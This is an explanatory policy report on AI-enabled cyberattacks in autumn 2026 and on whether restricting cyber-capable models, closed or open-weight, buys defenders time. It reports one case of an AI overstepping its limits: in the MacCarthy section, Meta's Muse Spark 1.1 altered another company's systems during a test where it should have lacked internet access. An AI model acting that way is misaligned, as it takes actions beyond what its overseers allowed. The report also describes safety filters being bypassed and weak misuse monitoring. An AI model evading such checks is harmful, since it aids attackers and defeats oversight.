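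Breaches are easier to count, but many require no new flaw. On 21 October, Microsoft reported that another group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX to try to sign in to cloud accounts at more than 2,250 organisations. The group guessed passwords and misused an application that the organisations already trusted, so the campaign would not add to a count of software vulnerabilities. In several cases, the group gained high-level access less than three hours after choosing a target.

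Other signs of trouble that autumn are ambiguous too. In November, outages disrupted Microsoft services and several US agencies. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of them to technical problems rather than attacks, and Johnson writes that the rush to patch flaws found with AI seems to have caused some. Kobie (2026) reports in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* that these companies could not keep up with the rise in attacks, but not all companies agreed that this was happening.

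### Why the model is usually unknown

The requests that reach a victim's systems look much the same whichever model wrote them, so investigators normally need records from the attacker's side to identify the model. Where those records exist depends on how the attacker used the model.

| How the attacker uses the model | Who may have a record |
|---|---|
| Through an account with the developer of a closed model | The developer |
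| Through an illegal reseller | The developer, but perhaps under the reseller's name |
| An open-weight model on a hosting company's service | The hosting company |
| An open-weight model on the attacker's own computers | Only the attacker |

Developers of closed models have published a great deal about misuse of their models. OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025. According to Inc.'s *AI Is Changing How Cyber Attacks Happen* (2026), Anthropic analysed 832 cases of AI-enabled threats from the year to March 2026 and found that 67 per cent of the attackers had used AI to prepare attacks, for instance by writing malicious software. Anthropic could also compare attackers by the techniques they asked for, which Z.ai could not do for people who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

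Published cases make closed models look more important to attackers than they are. Suppose that 100 attackers use closed models and developers catch half of them, while 300 run open-weight models privately and investigators identify the model in one case in 20. There would then be 50 published cases involving closed models and 15 involving open-weight ones. Closed models would account for 77 per cent of the published cases, although only 25 per cent of the attackers used them.

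The known cases with open-weight models are also a biased sample, because investigators are more likely to get evidence from careless attackers. CrowdStrike identified DeepSeek in the ministries campaign because the attackers' own server had at times exposed their files and records of the agents' work. It recovered similar files from the attackers in South Korea. Careless attackers are probably not the ones most likely to build difficult exploits, so the lack of a publicly known zero-day found with an open-weight model is only weak evidence that no attacker has found one that way.

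Attackers can also run a model on somebody else's hardware. Vehent reports that Google saw a group linked to China install open-weight models in cloud systems the group had broken into. The victims unknowingly supplied the computing power, and there was no account for an AI company to close.

In July, before most of these attacks, Joshua Saxe predicted in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers were unlikely to rely heavily on closed models, because the developers would monitor and block them. Attackers' use of DeepSeek fits this prediction, but the market for resold access suggests that some still find closed models worth the trouble, though nobody knows how many.

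### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued a few weeks before Black October that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview had leaked as an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration rather than a sudden jump in risk. His main evidence was GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable as Mythos Preview. Its weights had been public for over a month, and he saw little sign that much had changed. He called the warnings about open-weight models a testable prediction that was likely to prove wrong.

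The disclosures and reported attacks of October made Lambert reconsider. In his essay of 30 October, he wrote that he largely stood by his earlier view but was "nervous about it". He noted that he was not a security expert and conceded that he should have said what he meant by "fine". He also conceded that some people in AI safety deserved more credit for describing a new period of instability without exaggeration. He still thought others had exaggerated, including the podcaster Rob Wiblin, who had said that Mythos in the hands of criminals or hostile states would be "an actual disaster".

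Lambert distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people secure and public infrastructure failing. He thought October looked like the first. He also pointed out that finding a flaw is only one step towards harm. To use Epoch AI's Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker would still have to set up a website and get people to visit it.

He now expects the software industry to have to change how it works, at considerable expense, and trusts people to get by if they fix the most urgent problems first. He still sees open models as "providing balance", not only as a danger. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in.

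The official reports from November and December mostly support his description of an acceleration, since the NCSC and CISA saw familiar attacks happening faster and more often. His original evidence was weaker, because when he wrote that little had changed, people had been misusing ARTEX since at least August, but the FBI did not issue its first alert about the tool until 13 November.

Events after August also can't show what a leak in April would have done, because by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out, defenders had spent months fixing flaws that attackers with Mythos Preview could have used in April.

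## The argument for restricting access, premise by premise

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. That argument, like most later arguments for restricting a model because of its cyber skill, depends on four premises:

1. The model would give attackers something they could not get elsewhere.
2. Restriction keeps it from them for a useful time.
3. Defenders use that time to repair software.
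4. The benefit is greater than the cost to everyone who has to do without the model.

All four premises are matters of degree. A few weeks' delay might be worthwhile for a model that adds a great deal, but even a year's delay would achieve nothing if nobody fixed any vulnerabilities in the meantime.

### What attackers would gain

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, into a six-step test for the misuse of open-weight models. Anyone who applies it has to:

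- name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have
- describe the risk that exists without the model
- describe the defences that already exist
- look for evidence that the model adds risk
- ask how easily defenders could respond to the added risk
- state the assumptions and uncertainties

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete.

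Kapoor and colleagues also applied the test to the automated search for vulnerabilities and judged the marginal risk low. Attackers had used fuzzers for years, and they knew of nobody who had successfully automated the search with an open-weight model. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. But the judgement depended on defenders keeping the better tools and investing in using them, and on stronger models not dramatically changing the balance between attack and defence.

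That was in February 2024. By autumn 2026, attackers had used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash against South Korean financial institutions, so the missing evidence now exists. Defenders with access to the best closed models still have better tools. People now disagree about whether those defenders invest enough in using them, and whether the balance has changed.

The same test works for a closed model that its developer is withholding, if it is compared with models the public already has. Public models were already good at finding flaws, especially in a good harness, so Mythos Preview probably added much less there than in building exploits, where it was far ahead. In April the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Lambert quotes, predicted that Mythos Preview would give attackers "a cornucopia of zero-day exploits" for essentially all software. His prediction combines finding flaws with building exploits.

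A model that builds exploits would mainly help people who have a target but can neither write an exploit nor afford to buy one. Saxe argues that a skilled, well-funded team can already break into any organisation it chooses. Criminals who rely on weak passwords and old flaws don't need new exploits, and most of the attacks Britain's NCSC saw in autumn 2026 exploited familiar weaknesses. The number of people between these two groups is unknown.

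Withholding a model also denies attackers less as other models improve. Once anyone could download GLM-5.3, withholding Mythos Preview denied them little. GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards would still have added a lot to what attackers could do, judging by its success on AISI's hardest cyber range.

Comparing each release only with what is already available has a weakness, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls the "boiling frog" problem. Suppose that each of eight releases adds 10 per cent to the risk left by the one before. Each addition looks minor, but together they more than double the risk:

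1.1^8 ≈ 2.14

Moonshot defended releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by comparing it with models already available. If every company does this, each can truthfully say that it added little risk. The report proposes first deciding how much total risk is tolerable, then measuring each addition against that limit. It also notes that better defences can keep the marginal risk low even as models improve, so the total need not keep rising.

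A release can also add risk by giving attackers privacy. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models had to keep replacing their accounts, and that the developers' logs could later expose their methods and targets. An attacker can avoid both problems by running GLM-5.2 privately on eight Nvidia H200 chips. If Saxe is right, a weaker open-weight model may add more risk than a stronger closed one that its developer monitors.

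That depends on how good the monitoring is. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a fairly unskilled attacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged a total of only ten policy violations. Researchers reconstructed the attacks from files the attacker had left on a hacked server, not from the AI companies' logs.

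### How long restriction keeps it from them

The head start over open-weight models lasted almost five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. AISI calls such an interval "preparation time". Some people in Washington might have expected it to last longer. David Sacks said in June that the United States was six to nine months ahead of China in AI, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*.

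But attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight model. The public got Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, 63 days after the Mythos Preview announcement. From then on, the restriction depended on Fable 5's filters, and a better bypass than the one Amazon's researchers found could have ended the head start in June.

Vetting can fail too. Attackers buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, and the White House reportedly suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Access is probably harder to resell when a few hundred approved organisations use a model than when millions of customers do, but attackers could still get in with an approved organisation's leaked or stolen password.

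Uren thinks strict filters won't achieve much, because criminal hacking and legitimate security work look the same if the user's intent is unknown. This is a good objection to relying on filters, and it also supports vetted access, in which the developer finds out who users are before they can use the model.

A restriction that sometimes fails can still be useful, depending on the kind of harm. If ten criminal gangs want a model and two get it, the other eight have to attack with weaker tools, and there will probably be less extortion. But a single intelligence service with stolen access could search for flaws in software used around the world. Restriction is therefore more likely to reduce ordinary crime than espionage.

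### Whether defenders use the time

Fasano and colleagues cite the more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that Glasswing partners found as evidence of the head start. But finding a flaw protects users only after the maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it. Of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported by 2 November, only 12 per cent had a known fix.

A simple timeline shows how tight the schedule is. Under Anthropic's 90-plus-45-day policy, a flaw reported on the first day of the head start becomes public after 135 days, or 4.4 months, if its maintainers need the full 90 days to fix it. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months. The time to spare is

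lag − (months before the report + 4.4)

With a lag of 7 months, an open-weight model arrives 2.6 months after the end of the 45 days users have to install the fix. With a lag of 4 months, it arrives about 12 days before those 45 days end.

The outlook is worse for flaws found later. If a defender finds and reports a flaw three months into the head start, the timetable ends after 7.4 months, which is too late even with the longest lag.

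The table compares this with the 30-plus-30-day timetable that Anthropic will generally use for serious flaws reported from January 2027.

| Timetable and date of report | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 90 + 45 days, first day | 0.4 months late | 2.6 months to spare |
| 90 + 45 days, after three months | 3.4 months late | 0.4 months late |
| 30 + 30 days, first day | 2.0 months to spare | 5.0 months to spare |
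| 30 + 30 days, after three months | 1.0 month late | 2.0 months to spare |

In practice, defenders find flaws throughout the head start. If they report them at a steady rate, the share that completes the timetable in time is

1 − (length of the timetable ÷ lag)

With a lag of five months, which is close to the actual lag for Mythos Preview, the figure is 11 per cent under the old timetable and 61 per cent under the new one. When GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download, the full 135 days had passed only for flaws that Anthropic had reported by mid-April.

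These figures assume that every fix arrives exactly on the deadline. Mozilla fixes flaws much faster and sends users updates every week, so even a short head start is useful to it. Many open-source maintainers are much slower, and a shorter deadline doesn't increase the hours they can spend on fixes. If they miss it, Anthropic may publish the details of an unfixed flaw. A published fix can also reveal the flaw before users install it, so attackers may not have to wait for Anthropic's explanation.

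Defenders can also use the time to strengthen their networks. According to Steptoe's *President Trump Issues Executive Order on Advanced AI Review*, the order of 2 June gave the Defense Department and several civilian agencies 30 days to strengthen theirs against AI-driven threats. It also told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to set up a clearinghouse to share vulnerability data with technology companies. Stronger networks help against flaws that nobody has found yet, so these measures don't depend on how quickly maintainers work.

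### What restriction costs everyone else

Even if restricting access reduces the risk, it may do more harm than good. Kapoor and colleagues say their test can't be used to decide this, because it includes no method for weighing the added risk of a release against its added benefits.

Restrictions also harm the defenders they exclude. A security researcher told Axios that he used the strongest models to see how skills such as finding flaws were developing, and feared that restrictions would leave defenders fewer ways to anticipate what was coming. Saxe adds that security companies need the best models to build products that save defenders work.

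People who could not use Mythos Preview in April still had public models that were good at finding flaws and helping to fix them. The defenders among them mainly lacked help with building exploits. An exploit helps a defender confirm a flaw and judge its severity but is not usually necessary for writing the fix, whereas an attacker can do little with a flaw without one. Withholding a model whose main advantage is in building exploits therefore hinders each attacker more than each defender. But there are far more defenders, so their combined loss could still be greater than the attackers'.

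Smaller countries have less choice. By June, Project Glasswing covered organisations in more than 15 countries, which left out most of the world. An article in Just Security argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a leading model, and that many can't afford to rely entirely on expensive closed ones. They will adapt open models to their own languages and laws. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models.

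The American technology companies Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta made a similar argument in July, when they joined more than 20 others in an open letter against broad restrictions on open-weight models, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* (Miller, 2026). *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the companies feared such rules would weaken competition and push users towards Chinese systems. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks the clearest benefit of open models is preventing an extreme concentration of power, according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (Newsroom America, 2026).

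Commercial interests are involved here too, since Nvidia makes money when more people run their own models on its chips.

These objections are mostly to limits on publishing weights. A company that delays access to its own closed model for a few months doesn't stop anyone else from publishing a model. Microsoft and Nvidia therefore didn't contradict themselves by signing the letter and also being launch partners in Project Glasswing. Restriction harms competition much more if a government makes it compulsory or extends it to open-weight models.

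### The case that restriction is pointless

Saxe writes that "restriction is a losing battle" and that it makes people less safe. In Saxe's view, if everyone gets the best models, defenders have the advantages of greater numbers, more computing power, and the chance to check software before releasing it. Attackers can already train open-weight models for attacks, and those models are only months behind the best ones. Stopping them from spreading would require the United States and China to cooperate far more closely than they have on other issues.

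Saxe would therefore make the strongest closed models widely available, with monitoring, and have American companies publish stronger open-weight ones. The open-weight models would give attackers more to use in private, but Saxe considers that risk far smaller than the risk of the alternative, in which Chinese models that could be under Beijing's indirect control run commands on servers throughout the democratic world. Saxe doesn't estimate either risk.

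This case is weakest on the speed of repair. In June, Saxe wrote that defenders were fixing flaws found with AI much faster than attackers were exploiting new zero-days. That may have been true, but by November the number of open-source flaws reported by Anthropic that had no known fix had tripled. Attackers with a newly released model could search for the same flaws. Saxe's argument also fits September, when attackers could download GLM-5.3, better than it fits April, when no open-weight model came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits.

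### The adaptation buffer

Other people think restriction is worthwhile, but only for a limited time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, gives the clearest account in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She starts from the falling cost of reaching any given level of skill. The first model to reach it may require one of the world's largest computing clusters, but within a couple of years a similar model can often run on a powerful home computer.

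Toner therefore distinguishes two targets for policy. A "frontier target" is the most advanced models at any given time, which only a few companies can build. A "fixed-capability target" is a particular skill, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid. As a fixed skill became cheaper to reproduce, a government trying to stop it from spreading would have to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil put anyone with enough land under suspicion.

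The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that controls on nuclear weapons have been enormously expensive, but that governments could at least partly enforce them because such weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when a skill first appears in the best models and when it becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. She suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, building new skills into defensive software before attackers have them, and planning how to recover from a major attack.

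She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay the spread of the skill, and for this purpose she supports limited restrictions. The other is to see the skill coming earlier:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of a clear forecast

Issuing a forecast a month earlier gives defenders as much extra time as restricting access for another month, without excluding anyone. But useful forecasts may be hard to make. Anthropic did not set out to give Mythos Preview its skill at building exploits, and Z.ai wrote that GLM-5.3's cyber skill had developed faster than it expected.

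Toner warns that the buffer may be too short, or the necessary changes too difficult. She also worries that new techniques might suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Something close to this happened with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by further training a base model that had been public since June.

Her account fits what happened to Mythos Preview better than the view that restriction is pointless. The restriction gave defenders almost five months, and some used the time well. But she had in mind delays of months or years, and most maintainers would have needed more than five months.

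### Extending restriction to open weights

If open-weight models end the head start, one response is to restrict them too. MacCarthy (2026) makes the best case for this in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. MacCarthy opposes a general ban and wants open-weight models to go through the same safety review as closed ones. For example, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test in which it should not have had internet access. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy sees no reason for that to exempt it from testing.

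The usual objection is that testing safeguards is pointless when anyone can strip them out of a downloaded model. MacCarthy replies that people can also remove the safeguards of closed models, by fine-tuning the models or distilling their skills into another one. This reply is not very convincing, because distillation requires a great many answers from the closed model and further training, while MacCarthy concedes that removing an open model's safeguards sometimes takes only minutes. A better reason to test an open-weight model is to measure its skill before publication, when the developer can still decide not to release it and defenders can still prepare.

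MacCarthy says the review matters only if the government can ban a model that fails it. People normally get weights from sites such as Hugging Face or use the models through large cloud companies, and American law can reach both. A ban would drive dangerous models underground, where they would be less attractive to ordinary users, even if some criminals still got them.

A ban would work much better before a model is published than after. Copies of the attack tool ARTEX kept spreading after GitHub removed it. A large model is harder to pass around than a small program, but thousands of people may already have a copy by the time a government acts.

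For models from China, that would require China's help. MacCarthy thinks the two governments could cooperate on a narrow shared concern such as cyberattacks, and proposes allowing only models that pass the review into the American market. That would give Chinese companies a reason to comply, though a company that sells mainly at home might publish its weights anyway. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also argues that controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

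### Putting the effort into patching

Uren calls the attempt to keep dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to improve security in public and private systems to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) called on organisations in June to get ready.

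The idea is older than Mythos. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which models companies build and how those models spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with harmful ones. They urged societies to put more effort into adapting to advanced AI.

Much of the work is routine. Saxe, who also favours this approach, lists administrator login pages that anyone on the internet can reach, accounts without a second login step, old software with known flaws, and networks that let an intruder move freely between machines. The attacks of autumn 2026 support focusing on these basics, since the NCSC said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

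Fixing known weaknesses would help less against a zero-day in a browser, or on a medical device that its owner can update only once a year. It is also slow. Organisations have known about most of the weaknesses on Saxe's list for decades and are unlikely to fix them all in five months. That makes extra time more valuable, so wanting more patching is not a reason to reject a temporary restriction. Toner would use the extra time for much the same work. She and Uren also agree that nobody can permanently stop these skills from spreading, but they disagree on whether a delay of a few months is worth the trouble.

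### Current proposals on open-weight releases

**United States.** Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that the executive order of 2 June said it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The order set up voluntary testing for up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework for this testing in August but had not published it by 13 October. MacCarthy reports that the framework apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, it leaves out the models that, unlike closed ones, nobody can withdraw after release.

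Critics also object to the secrecy. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the June order against Anthropic made the framework voluntary in name only. The think tank accepts that a president may need the power to temporarily restrict a dangerous model, including an open-weight one, but wants Congress to require public disclosure and court review. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) adds that it is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, and that any licensing system should include free-speech protections in case they do.

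Other American proposals are mainly about competition with China, and the ones below would not stop an attacker from downloading a model. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). By mid-October, the government had not blacklisted any Chinese company for distilling American models, and *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government purchases instead of a general ban. Officials have also discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*.

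The software industry is still lobbying against restrictions. On 2 December, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance had stressed the models' benefits across the economy, including lower costs.

**United Kingdom.** AISI's July study describes the release of highly cyber-capable weights as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" but does not propose a ban. AISI also values open-weight models because users can run them privately and the supplier can't change or withdraw them. It recommends combining partial measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and says no current approach guarantees safety.

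The European Union's AI Act exempts open-weight models from some of its obligations, as Kapoor and colleagues noted just after negotiators agreed the law. The exemption does not cover models that the Act classes as posing a systemic risk. In *Beyond the Binary*, written for a Brussels think tank, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) argue that existing rules are not equipped for advanced models that cannot be withdrawn once released, and they look for options between fully open and fully closed release.

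On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, 23 of them in AI. It would ban exports of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data, and from AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information systems, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

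The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). It therefore would not affect models such as GLM-5.3, whose weights are already public. New open-source exports of restricted technology would go through a simplified licensing process. Depending on how the ministries apply it, this process could let China examine a model before publication, when MacCarthy's proposal would need China's help. But the draft is mainly meant to keep valuable technology in the country, though the commerce ministry also mentioned preventing misuse, so a licence might not involve any test of cyber skill.

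The draft also leaves out foreign customers who use a model through a Chinese company's servers. It separates transferring a technology from providing access to it, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026). By contrast, the US order against Anthropic required a licence for foreigners merely to use the models. Until the ministries adopt a final list, exporters have to register some transfers in advance.
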